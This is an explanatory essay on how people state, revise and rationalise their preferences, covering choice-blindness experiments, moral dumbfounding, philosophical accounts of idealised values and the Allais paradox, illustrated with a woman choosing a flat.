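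Without help, people made the right decision about two thirds of the time. They also set a lower bar for good-looking applicants. The researchers measured this bias as the bar for less attractive applicants minus the bar for more attractive ones, which would be zero if people treated both alike. The results below come from the second round, which retested the most promising entries on paid participants.

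| What participants did first | Correct decisions | Difference in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 0.12 |
| Learned to accept anyone who met two of three standards | 80.3% | 0.02 |
| Learned to accept anyone above average overall | 73.7% | 0.01 |
| Learned a more complicated rule | 64.5% | 0.00 |
| Estimated the average scores and wrote their own rule | 67.4% | 0.04 |
| Set their own thresholds after learning the range of scores | 66.7% | 0.10 |
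| Chose one criterion and wrote a rule for it | 65.0% | 0.06 |

The two most successful entries gave people a simple rule and a few practice cases with feedback. In one, the rule was to accept anyone who met at least two of three standards: a science grade above 3.3, excellent letters, and an interview score above 80. Practice alone doesn't explain the improvement, because people who practised on 32 applicants without being given a rule got only 69.2% right.

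Rules that people made for themselves helped much less. Those who estimated the average scores and then wrote a rule became somewhat fairer but no more accurate. One participant required one grade above 3.5, the other above 3.1, letters rated at least good, and an interview score above 77. Somebody who applied that rule perfectly would have been right 67.2% of the time, about as often as people with no rule. In another entry, people read about the benefits of committing in advance and set a minimum for each of the four qualifications. This made no reliable difference to accuracy or fairness in the first round, so the researchers did not test it again.

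The benefit to fairness was also uneven. When applications showed a political party as well as a face, people who had written their own rules favoured their own party less but favoured attractive applicants as much as before. Among 2,162 people who said they had hiring experience, writing a rule slightly reduced the preference for attractive applicants. Across the three rounds that dealt only with attractiveness, writing a rule reduced that preference by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for each of the two best entries.

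Roy and colleagues suggest that following even a mediocre rule can draw people's attention away from the photograph, so that they make no fewer mistakes but spread them more evenly over the applicants. The researchers did not check whether participants followed their rules, so some rules may have been better than the results imply.

The contest is better evidence about whether setting criteria helps than about whether criteria change. People can favour an attractive applicant without changing their view of what matters, by giving that applicant the benefit of the doubt in close cases. A list of criteria does little to prevent this unless it also includes a rule for combining them and a minimum standard for acceptance. Ruth could use her three weights to work out which of two flats scores higher, but not whether either is good enough to take.

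The accuracy figures also don't carry over directly to preferences. The researchers had decided what made a good applicant, and the best entries worked partly by telling participants something close to the answer. Nobody can give Ruth a rule that leads to the right flat without first knowing what she values. She is more like the participants who had to write their own rules, and their decisions became a little more consistent but no better.

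### When it helps to have an ideal in mind

Criteria that predict choices imperfectly can still make choosing easier. Alexander Chernev (2003) studied this in four experiments in *When More Is Less and Less Is More*. He had people choose from larger or smaller selections, and compared those who already had an ideal combination of features in mind with those who did not.

People who had an ideal in mind found it easier to choose from large selections and preferred their choice more strongly. Chernev argues that they only had to find the option closest to their ideal, while people without one had to work out what they wanted and compare the options at the same time, and each extra option made both tasks harder.

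With small selections, the effect reversed, and having an ideal in mind weakened people's preference for what they chose, probably because a small selection is less likely to include anything close to that ideal. If Ruth knows exactly what she wants, she may find forty listings easier to handle than her less decided friend would, but she may also be more disappointed if the agent has only two flats to show her.

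A stronger preference doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice, though. Someone looking for the closest match to an ideal will pay little attention to features the ideal doesn't include. This saves effort when the ideal is good, but someone with a poor ideal may choose quickly and confidently without noticing the option that would have changed their mind. If some preferences lie dormant, as Simonson believes, a firm ideal could keep them dormant.

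### Committing early or staying open

The agent could ask Ruth to fix her weights before the first viewing and hold her to them. That would stop her from falling for a flat because of its expensive furniture, which the owner will take away, and then persuading herself that she had always cared most about light. It would also stop her from discovering in a bright room that light matters more to her than she had thought. In both cases, the agent would see the weight on light rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

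Uhlmann and Cohen's method suggests a way to tell them apart. They gave the same qualifications to different applicants and checked whether the criteria depended on the qualifications or the person. Ruth could try a similar test. If she has really learned that light matters, she should also think better of other bright flats, including ones she doesn't otherwise like. If light only seems important when she is thinking about flat A, something else about flat A is probably attracting her. This test needs at least a few more flats, and it relies on Ruth answering honestly when she already has a favourite.

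Early commitment also preserves any flaws in the original criteria. If Ruth forgot to mention noise, she would have to ignore it at the viewing. If she misjudged the range of journeys, she would have to keep a weight for commuting that didn't suit the flats on offer. The contest included a mild case of this problem, in which people whose rule was to accept applicants who were above average overall accepted only 39% of all applicants, although the instructions asked for about half.

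One way to reduce these drawbacks is to show people the range of options before they commit, while hiding anything that might make them favour a particular one. An employer could see the spread of qualifications among all the applicants, without their names, and then settle the criteria. The contest provides only limited support for this idea. Two entries had people set their own criteria with some knowledge of the scores. The entry in which they estimated the averages made decisions modestly fairer, but the one in which they were told the range had no reliable effect in the second round.

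Another approach is to record the first set of criteria and allow changes, but ask for a reason each time. Ruth's agent would then have both sets of weights and could see when they diverged. People may still deceive themselves, because those who shift their criteria usually have a respectable reason to offer, and explaining a new preference may strengthen or change it.

How strictly to hold people to their criteria also depends on who would be harmed by a change. An employer owes all applicants the same standard, and changing it to suit a favourite is unfair to the others. Preventing this may be worth giving up some of what the employer could learn from meeting the applicants. But if Ruth changes her mind when she views the two flats and turns out to be wrong, she is the one who will spend extra time on the train.

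## The reasons people give after they have chosen

Ruth has signed the lease on flat A, and a friend asks why she chose it. She says it was for the light in the living room. That may well be true, but she might have given the same answer if she had chosen it for the owner's expensive furniture, because she now has to justify her choice and light is a respectable reason.

Post-hoc rationalisation means giving reasons for a choice after making it, so that it looks justified. People who hear these reasons can rarely check them. Psychologists in Lund, Sweden, found a way to check them by asking people to explain choices they had not made.

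### Swapping the chosen face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter held up the two photographs, the participant pointed to one, and the experimenter laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In some rounds the participant then picked it up and explained the choice.

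In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph and used a card trick to give the participant the face they had just rejected. The experimenter then asked why they had chosen it. Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness.

The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 354 swaps. In 46 of these, or 13%, participants showed any sign of noticing at the time, including a remark that something had gone wrong.

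The researchers also looked for people who had noticed but kept quiet. After the last pair, they asked increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick. Anyone who now claimed to have noticed had the chance to pick out the swapped photographs. Even when they counted people who also picked out some unswapped ones, the total was no more than 26%. It was lower when they excluded everything after a person's first detection, which they did because someone who has caught one swap will watch for others.

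People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds, but even then they noticed no more than 27% of them as they happened. They were no better at noticing swaps between faces that looked less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick on them.

Raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between those that did and those that did not. People who held the wrong face were no more likely to laugh or to say they had no reason. Some of their explanations could only be about the face in their hand, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had liked her smile.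 Many were too general to fit one face better than the other.

The explanations averaged fewer than 40 characters, so they left little room for differences to show. Still, the method improves on the stockings study, where the researchers had to compare many shoppers to show that position mattered. With a swap, researchers know that a particular person's reason cannot explain that person's choice. Johansson and colleagues introduced the method partly to revive the line of research Nisbett and Wilson had begun.

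### Defending the opposite opinion

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions, which matter more to most people than which of two strangers is prettier. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email.

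The questionnaire was two pages on a clipboard. When people turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a lightly glued slip of paper had come away and exposed new wording underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to. Each person discussed three answers, two of which the researchers had reversed.

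People corrected about half of the reversed answers, usually by saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% accepted at least one reversal. Raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts and agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their original view.

People with more extreme ratings corrected more reversals, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. Politically active people were more likely to notice reversals of topical issues than of abstract principles.

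The experimenter summed up each answer with a question such as "so you do agree that…?" before asking for an explanation. This made sure people understood what their rating now implied. It may also have made objecting more awkward, since they had to contradict the experimenter as well as what was on the page.

### What happens to the opinion afterwards

In the moral survey, the researchers explained the trick straight away, so nobody could tell whether people would have kept their new opinions. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. In two experiments, 140 and 232 participants used a tablet to mark how much they agreed with 12 political proposals, on a line scored as 100 millimetres long. The tablet then showed them four of their answers again, with two moved to the other side of the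 midpoint. Half of the participants only had to read these answers out and say what they meant, while the others also had to give reasons for them.

People again accepted about half of the false answers. They rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The two experiments together give roughly these average shifts towards the false answer:

| False answers | A few minutes later | About a week later |
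|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 3 to 4 mm | 2 mm |
| Accepted without explanation | 20 mm | 10 mm |
| Accepted and explained | 30 mm | 20 mm |

A week later, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side from where the person had originally put them, compared with 12% and 17% of the answers that the tablet had not changed.

The table exaggerates the effect of the trick, because people chose which false answers to accept and tended to accept those where they had been less confident to begin with. The tablet chose at random which answers to move, so a fairer comparison is between all the answers it moved and all those it left alone. After a few minutes, the moved answers had shifted by about 12 or 13 mm more than the others. After a week, the difference was about 5 mm in the first experiment and 7 mm in the second. That is still a notable effect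 from a single false answer that nobody mentioned again.

The evidence that explaining adds to the shift is weaker. Across all the moved answers, Strandberg and colleagues found that explaining made no statistically significant difference in either experiment. It made a difference only among the answers people accepted. People who had to explain also corrected somewhat more of the moved answers, so the people who accepted them may have differed between the two groups. People who spent longer explaining an accepted answer did not shift more.

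Strandberg and colleagues think people work out their opinions partly from what they believe they said before, much as they would work out somebody else's. A person who remembers disagreeing but sees a record of having agreed has two pieces of evidence, and may reasonably settle somewhere in between. On this view, Ruth may use the explanation she gave her friend as evidence about herself when she next looks for a flat.

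Reversing people's answers does not always change how they intend to vote. In an earlier Swedish study, it shifted voting intentions between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such change in Argentina. Participants there were also less confident about swapped answers than about real ones, even when they had not detected the swap.

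### Memory, silence and trust

Someone who accepts a swap may have forgotten what they chose, or may have noticed and said nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tried to find out which. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which then showed them the wrong photograph in eight of 30 rounds. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the swaps and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. People identified 84% of the swapped pairs, including 83% of those they had not objected to earlier.

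The researchers then repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of unfamiliar women, like those in the 2005 study. People objected to 60% of the swaps, about as often as before, but later identified only 43%. They identified 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so some of the original choice blindness was probably ordinary forgetting.

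Ten people in the first experiment never objected to being shown the wrong photographs, and nine of them said they had assumed this was part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the photograph in front of them. If they knew they were doing this, they were playing along rather than confabulating, because a confabulation is sincere. Others had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key.

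Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they did not report. This may be too high, because people picked out the swapped pairs only after learning about the trick. Someone who remembered explaining one photograph but preferred the other could have inferred a swap. The researchers also found that pupils, which widen when people are surprised, widened more after swaps than after genuine choices, whether or not people objected. This shows that people reacted to the swaps, but not that they knew what was wrong.

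People also object less when they trust whoever hands them the result. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants were given hints about the experimenter's competence. They reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. In ordinary life, Ruth would be sensible to doubt her own memory before suspecting her letting agent of a deliberate swap.

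Silence and politeness don't fully explain why people accept the swaps, though. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), eighty people chose between faces on a screen by moving a cursor, and could then easily object by pressing a button marked "I actually prefer the other face". They still accepted 77% of the swaps. In other rounds, the computer dragged the cursor to the face they did not want and then showed them that face. They accepted it only 27% of the time, although in both cases they were shown the face they had not wanted.

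In rounds that combined the two tricks, the computer dragged the cursor to the wrong side but then showed people the face they had wanted, and they rejected it 59% of the time. Somebody who clearly remembered the chosen face would have had no reason to reject it. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people judged what they had chosen partly by whether the movement felt right.

It is also unclear how much caring about a choice protects people from choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) found no effect of self-relevance. But Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. The rate of choice blindness therefore depends heavily on the task, and we can't use the 13% from the first study to predict how often Ruth would notice that she had the keys to the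 wrong flat. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) did find, however, that people who compare answers from AI systems miss most such swaps.

### A fluent reason proves little about an earlier preference

Even if many participants noticed more than they admitted, some sincerely defended faces and opinions they had rejected minutes earlier, as fluently as they defended their real choices. A listener therefore cannot tell from a good explanation whether the speaker held the preference before being asked.

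Confabulated explanations can look just like explanations of real choices, so a better test is needed to tell them apart, but most explanations of real choices may still be true. The similarity therefore does not support the more radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is normal and truthful explanation is the exception that needs proving. People who explained their real choices had information that could have made their explanations true, and the experiments did not check whether they used it. Morris and colleagues did check, and found that people who had chosen among imaginary homes reported their attribute weights quite accurately.

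The experiments do not show that people lack preferences either, since a person can have a view and still lose track of it when a trusted record contradicts it. On the political survey, unaltered answers had barely changed on average a week later. People were also better at catching false answers when their real ones had been strong and confident. Hall and colleagues considered treating an opinion as unreal if the person did not catch the swap, but by that standard about half of their participants would have had no real views on the main moral controversies in the news.

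### Judgements that outlast their reasons

People can also hold on to a judgement after every reason they offer for it seems to have failed. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy called this moral dumbfounding in a 2000 manuscript. In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said it was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and when they mentioned emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that there was none. Many gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong.

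Haidt built on this in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), arguing that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people mostly reason afterwards, to justify themselves to others. Hall and colleagues think their results fit only part of this account. People did construct arguments afterwards, but if a gut feeling had produced the original judgement, the reversed statement should have felt wrong.

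In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman disputed that people were really dumbfounded. They found that many participants did not believe the siblings' behaviour was harmless, even though the story said it was. Others thought incest was wrong whether or not it harmed anyone, so facts about contraception could not rebut their objection. Both groups had reasons for their judgement and no cause to think anyone had refuted them. The researchers could still manoeuvre them into looking dumbfounded, but the participants later took it back. After allowing for what participants actually believed, the researchers put the rate of true dumbfounding at about zero.

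Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that agreeing with a reason when a researcher offers it does not show that one's judgement rests on it. They looked for people who also mentioned the reason unprompted and applied it consistently to other cases. Few did so when the reason was harm, and by this stricter standard some dumbfounding remained. Master lists of objectives raise a similar problem, because people may sincerely tick something they had never considered. But the stricter standard may miss people who rely on a reason they can't put into words in an interview.

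Both sides' results are a reason for caution when testing people's preferences by arguing against them. Suppose Ruth refuses a ground-floor flat because she is afraid of burglars, and the agent tells her the building has never had a burglary. If she still refuses, she may be dumbfounded, but she may equally think the agent is wrong or that a burglary could still happen.

### A case for rationalising

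Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that rationalisation is useful. When people rationalise, they start from an action and work out which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible, whereas people deciding what to do reason from their beliefs and desires to an action. After rationalising, they often adopt the beliefs and desires they worked out as their own.

Cushman argues that people can learn from rationalising their actions. Much of what they do comes from instinct, habit or social norms rather than reasoning. But evolution has shaped instincts, past rewards have shaped habits, and norms may reflect what generations of other people learned. The resulting actions can therefore contain information that the person has never put into words. Rationalising extracts this information in a form the person can use in later reasoning.

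Suppose Ruth has always walked home the long way, beside a canal, purely out of habit. When a colleague asks why, she says she likes being near water. She made up this explanation of what caused her walks, since she never reasoned about which route to take. But the habit probably lasted because the walks were pleasant, and now that she has put the preference into words, she can tell a letting agent that she wants to live near water.

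This can only work if the action contained good information. A habit or instinct may have developed in circumstances that no longer hold. In the choice blindness experiments, the experimenter secretly swapped the option people had chosen for another, so those who drew conclusions from the supposed choice learned something false about themselves. Cushman proposes a purpose for rationalisation but leaves open how often it improves people's later decisions.

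It also changes which of the four tests matters most. If Cushman is right, a reason can fail the test of causal accuracy and still help someone choose well next time. Anyone who wants to know why Ruth took flat A should care that her reason is made up, but Ruth may care more about whether it helps her find a flat she will enjoy.

### Reasons given before and after, compared

The four tests of coherence favour different moments.

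| Test | Reasons given before seeing the options | Reasons given after choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Support general criteria, but not yet a particular option | Almost always support the choice, because people can select them to fit |
| Stability | May change when people learn what is available | May last for a week or more even if they are false |
| Prediction | Face a real test in the coming choice | Can only forecast the next choice |
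| Causal accuracy | Forecast what will move the choice | Can draw on memory of the choice, but also on a wish to defend it |

After a choice, the least informative test is whether people's reasons fit what they say they prefer. People who defended an opinion that had been swapped for their own passed this test, as did the evaluators in the hiring experiments who adjusted their criteria to suit a candidate. Before a choice, the test can at least expose muddled criteria, such as when someone wants a short commute so they can spend evenings with friends, but those friends live on the other side of town.

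Ruth's consistency can be misleading both before and after she sees the options. She may repeat her first answer only because she has seen nothing to change her mind, and her later answer only because she remembers giving it.

An advantage of reasons given beforehand is that the later choice can show them to be poor predictions. Ruth's first answer failed this test when she took the flat with the long commute. What she tells her friend about light can't be tested this way until she moves again. It may still be the better forecast, since it draws on having seen real flats, much as the weights in Cash and Oppenheimer's study drew on earlier choices.

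It is hard to compare the causal accuracy of reasons given before and after a choice, because a reason given beforehand does not yet report what caused anything. It can become a cause if the person acts on it, as Ruth would if she took her list to the viewing and followed it. After she chooses, there is a cause for her to report, and she may remember standing in the bright room and deciding, but she also has a motive to justify the lease she signed. The agent's record of her earlier answer is useful because she cannot have invented that answer to justify a flat she hadn't seen.

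A reason Ruth gives both before seeing the flats and after choosing one is more credible than a reason she gives only once, because the earlier answer was not a defence of the lease and the later one does not depend on a guess about what the flats would be like. The two answers are not fully independent, though. Ruth may repeat the reason to seem consistent, or because giving it the first time made it matter more to her.

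## When a stated preference can stand in for a considered value

Ruth could give the same reason before and after choosing a flat and still reject that reason once she had thought about it properly. Anyone who asks what she wants presumably hopes to learn her considered values, but nobody can observe those directly, so they have to use her answer as a proxy. How good a proxy it is depends partly on what counts as thinking properly, and philosophers have proposed several standards for that.

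### Judgements, principles and facts

John Rawls proposed the best-known standard in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though his subject was justice, not personal preference. He starts from considered judgements, which people make in conditions that favour good judgement. This excludes judgements people make when they are hesitant, upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from a particular answer. A person then looks for general principles that account for the remaining judgements. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person may revise either, and keeps revising until the principles and judgements fit. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium. He later called it wide if the person has also considered rival principles and the arguments for them.

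Suppose Ruth believes that friends matter more than comfort, but also feels sure that she would be miserable in flat B because it is darker. She may decide that the principle is too simple, or that the feeling would pass. In reflective equilibrium, neither the principle nor the feeling has automatic priority, so Ruth is not held to the criteria she stated first. Her answers so far would hardly count as considered judgements. She hesitated when the agent first asked because she barely knew the city, and by the time her friend asked, she had signed a lease and had a motive to defend her choice.

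Richard Brandt thought people could reach this kind of balance just by rearranging their prejudices. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed instead that people test their desires by repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, and seeing which desires survive. Nobody may use praise, pressure or loaded language, so that any change comes from the facts alone. Brandt calls this process cognitive psychotherapy, and calls a desire rational if it would survive it.

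He was thinking of desires with dubious origins. For example, someone bitten by a dog in childhood may avoid all dogs, and repeatedly picturing how gentle most dogs are should weaken that aversion. If Ruth's dread of commuting comes from one unusually bad railway line, the same treatment might cure it.

But whether a desire survives the facts is a strange test of whether it is rational. A phobia may be so deep that no facts can shift it, and it would then be rational by Brandt's definition. Vivid facts can also destroy harmless desires. Allan Gibbard gave the example of someone who dwells on how people's bodies digest food and can no longer bear to eat in company.

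### What a fully informed person would want

Full-information accounts keep Brandt's emphasis on facts but do not require his therapy. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what they would want now if they accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the results of every course open to them. In the modern version, as the philosopher Dale Dorsey describes it, a person's good depends on what they would desire with full information or full experience.

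Peter Railton refined the idea in 1986 by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. This matters because a well-informed person has different needs from a less informed one. A Ruth who knew every street would not need a map, but she would want the real Ruth to have one.

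For everyday purposes, it is sensible to follow these accounts and correct people's factual mistakes before relying on what they say they want. Difficulties arise when the imagined person has to know everything.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that some of the relevant knowledge comes only from living a life. Part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community, for instance, is not knowing much about the alternatives. Nobody can have that experience while also remembering life as a city lawyer. Sobel considers having someone live each life in turn, forgetting the others, and recover all the memories at the end. He doubts that this person would have a single point of view from which to rank the lives.

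Connie Rosati (1995) asked why Ruth should care what this fully informed person wants. Taking in so much information would change Ruth's character, including what she can enjoy, and she might not regard the result as an improvement or even as herself. Full information alone doesn't make advice from someone so different authoritative for her.

Don Loeb raised a related problem in the same year. What people end up wanting may depend on how they acquire the information. Suppose Ruth first learns how lonely newcomers to cities often are, and then judges everything else about a flat by how easily she can meet people. If she had first spent a winter in a dark room, she might have judged everything by light instead. Both versions of Ruth could end up knowing the same facts but still disagree about the two flats. In that case, there would be no single answer to what Ruth would want if she knew everything.

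*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses this problem as one of three for the view that you should value what an idealised version of you would value. It calls them circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Circularity arises because somebody has to decide which kind of idealisation counts. If Ruth decides by her present values, those values already have some authority of their own. If she leaves the decision to her idealised self, she needs to know which idealised self to ask. Indeterminacy is Loeb's problem on a larger scale, since people can reflect in many ways and for different lengths of time. Passivity is the mistake of treating your values as something to discover when you partly have to decide them. Carlsmith concludes that you cannot forever try to approximate the person you would become in ideal conditions, and have to create yourself, often here and now.

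These objections count more against treating idealised values as the final authority on what is good for someone than against using them as a practical guide. Ruth can still be wrong about which flat would let her see her friends, and she can still choose to trust what she thinks after a night's sleep more than what she thinks in front of a salesman. Her stated preference can be a reasonable practical proxy for her considered values if she formed it without important factual mistakes and in a way she would trust. We cannot assume it is a proxy for a single set of values that all reflection would reach, because there may be no such set.

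### Does a justification have to report causes?

Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The reason may still justify what they did, so we can ask whether somebody who wants to know Ruth's considered values should care about causes at all.

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) gives a reason to think that causes often matter less than psychologists assume. When someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you usually think about the weather, not your own mind. Moran extends this to other attitudes that depend on reasons. If the agent asks Ruth which flat she prefers, she will normally think about the flats. When she concludes that flat B is better because of the train, she is making up her mind, not simply describing a preference she already had. Complaining that she misreported her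 earlier state would therefore miss the point.

Moran contrasts this with learning about yourself as an observer would. A patient may accept her analyst's evidence that she feels betrayed, without being able to see that anyone betrayed her. She knows about the feeling but cannot express it as her own view. If Ruth learned her attribute weights only from a statistical model of her choices, she would know them in a similarly detached way, as would anyone else who read the results.

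The account works better for some preferences than for others. Ruth can weigh reasons and decide that she ought to live near her friends, but she can't decide to like strawberry jam that way.

Krista Lawlor replied to this kind of view in *Elusive Reasons* (2003), using Wilson's research on giving reasons. People in those experiments made up their minds by finding reasons, as Moran describes, but the resulting attitudes often did not last. Lawlor argues that people can therefore form their own attitudes and still lack authority when they say what those attitudes are. If Ruth says "I prefer flat B" on Monday but feels and acts otherwise from Wednesday, she made up her mind only briefly.

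In the version where Ruth leaned towards flat A, she chose flat B after the agent asked her on the pavement to explain her preference. On Moran's view, she did nothing wrong by giving reasons that had not influenced her at the viewing, because she was deciding, and a shorter journey is a good reason. Lawlor's view depends on what happens next. A month later, Ruth is disappointed, like the women who explained their taste in posters and were less satisfied weeks afterwards.

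We can't tell from her disappointment which preference was closer to her considered values. Suppose the agent reminds her of what she said about evenings with friends. If Ruth says she had forgotten, and those evenings are worth a dark kitchen, her commitment had only slipped her mind. If she says she can't think why the train seemed so important, she never had much of a commitment. By Brandt's test, the conversation on the pavement was also flawed. Ruth pictured the timetable clearly because the agent asked for things she could put into words, but she pictured the bright room less clearly. It would have been fairer if the agent had taken her back upstairs before asking her to decide.

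### When people see themselves break a principle

Few people can spend a month working toward wide reflective equilibrium, but experimenters can recreate a small part of the process. They have people state a principle, show them that their choices violate it, and see whether they revise the principle or the choices.

The idea goes back to an argument between Maurice Allais, a French economist, and Leonard Savage, an American statistician who had proposed a set of axioms for rational choice. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais asked Savage to make two choices between gambles. In the version in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a draw from 100 numbered tickets could decide the prizes as follows:

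| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as many people do. These preferences violated his own axiom, the sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they choose. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4. Without those tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4, so anyone who prefers gamble 1 should also prefer gamble 3.

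The conflict also appears in the algebra. Let u stand for how much a person values a prize, in thousands of dollars, and set u(0) to zero. Someone who values a gamble at the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities, prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 only if

u(500) > 0.10 × u(2,500) + 0.89 × u(500), and so 0.11 × u(500) > 0.10 × u(2,500).

The same person prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3 only if 0.10 × u(2,500) > 0.11 × u(500), which is the opposite.

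Allais had presented only the prizes and their probabilities. When Savage later set out the gambles as tickets, he changed his second choice to gamble 3 and wrote that he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trivial. The man then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

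It is not obvious what Savage's error was, because he had known all the prizes and probabilities from the start and the tickets only made different comparisons stand out. In Allais's presentation, the risk of winning nothing in the second choice is either 89% or 90%, a difference that hardly seems to matter. In the table, ticket 1 wins half a million dollars under one gamble and nothing under the other. Savage approved of looking at the problem as the table shows it, but another person might approve of Allais's presentation.

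Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people agreed with Savage in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). Of their 29 participants, 59% made the same pair of choices Savage had made at first. Those people then read an argument for the sure-thing principle, while the others read an argument for breaking it. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and the argument for breaking the principle was marginally more persuasive. In a second experiment, different people rated the two arguments before choosing. They tended to rate the argument for breaking the principle higher, but mostly made choices that followed the principle.

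Slovic and Tversky used small samples and imaginary money. Two economists later repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real payments. The share who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after reading an argument, but many people switched. Of the 60 who had broken the principle and read the argument for it, 32 switched to following it. Of the 87 who had followed it and read the opposite argument, 31 switched to the choices that Allais defended. A person's "considered" view could easily have depended on which side they heard.

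### Which side people revise

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people to endorse general principles before applying them to particular gambles. They used six axioms, including transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Transitivity requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A again when C is no longer available.

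The experiment had three stages:

1. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. They decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that this could affect their payment.
2. They made 33 choices between gambles that the researchers had picked to tempt people into breaking the axioms.
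3. They saw each case in which their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

People accepted each axiom about 85% of the time, but accepting an axiom did not make them more likely to follow it. They broke axioms they had accepted in 30% of cases and axioms they had not accepted in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance.

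To find out whether people would accept any rule put in front of them, the researchers included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer C to A. People accepted these only about 10% of the time. The researchers also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people. It covered only independence, an axiom closely related to the sure-thing principle, and its opposite. People resolved the conflicts as follows:

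| Rule people had accepted and then broken | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms (468 violations) | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Opposites of the axioms (124) | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online (471) | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online (216) | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choices usually kept the axiom and changed the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices as mistakes by people's own standards, though they caution against concluding that violations are mistakes in general. Tiredness may explain why people left some conflicts unresolved. They left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time an axiom came up for revision and 40% the last time, but this difference could be due to chance.

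The online results are less reassuring, because people changed their choices to fit a deliberately unappealing rule just as often as to fit a respected axiom. Some may have answered carelessly or followed whatever rule was on the screen. In the same experiment, people who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to change their choices than to drop the axiom (36% versus 17%), while above-average scorers were about equally likely to do either.

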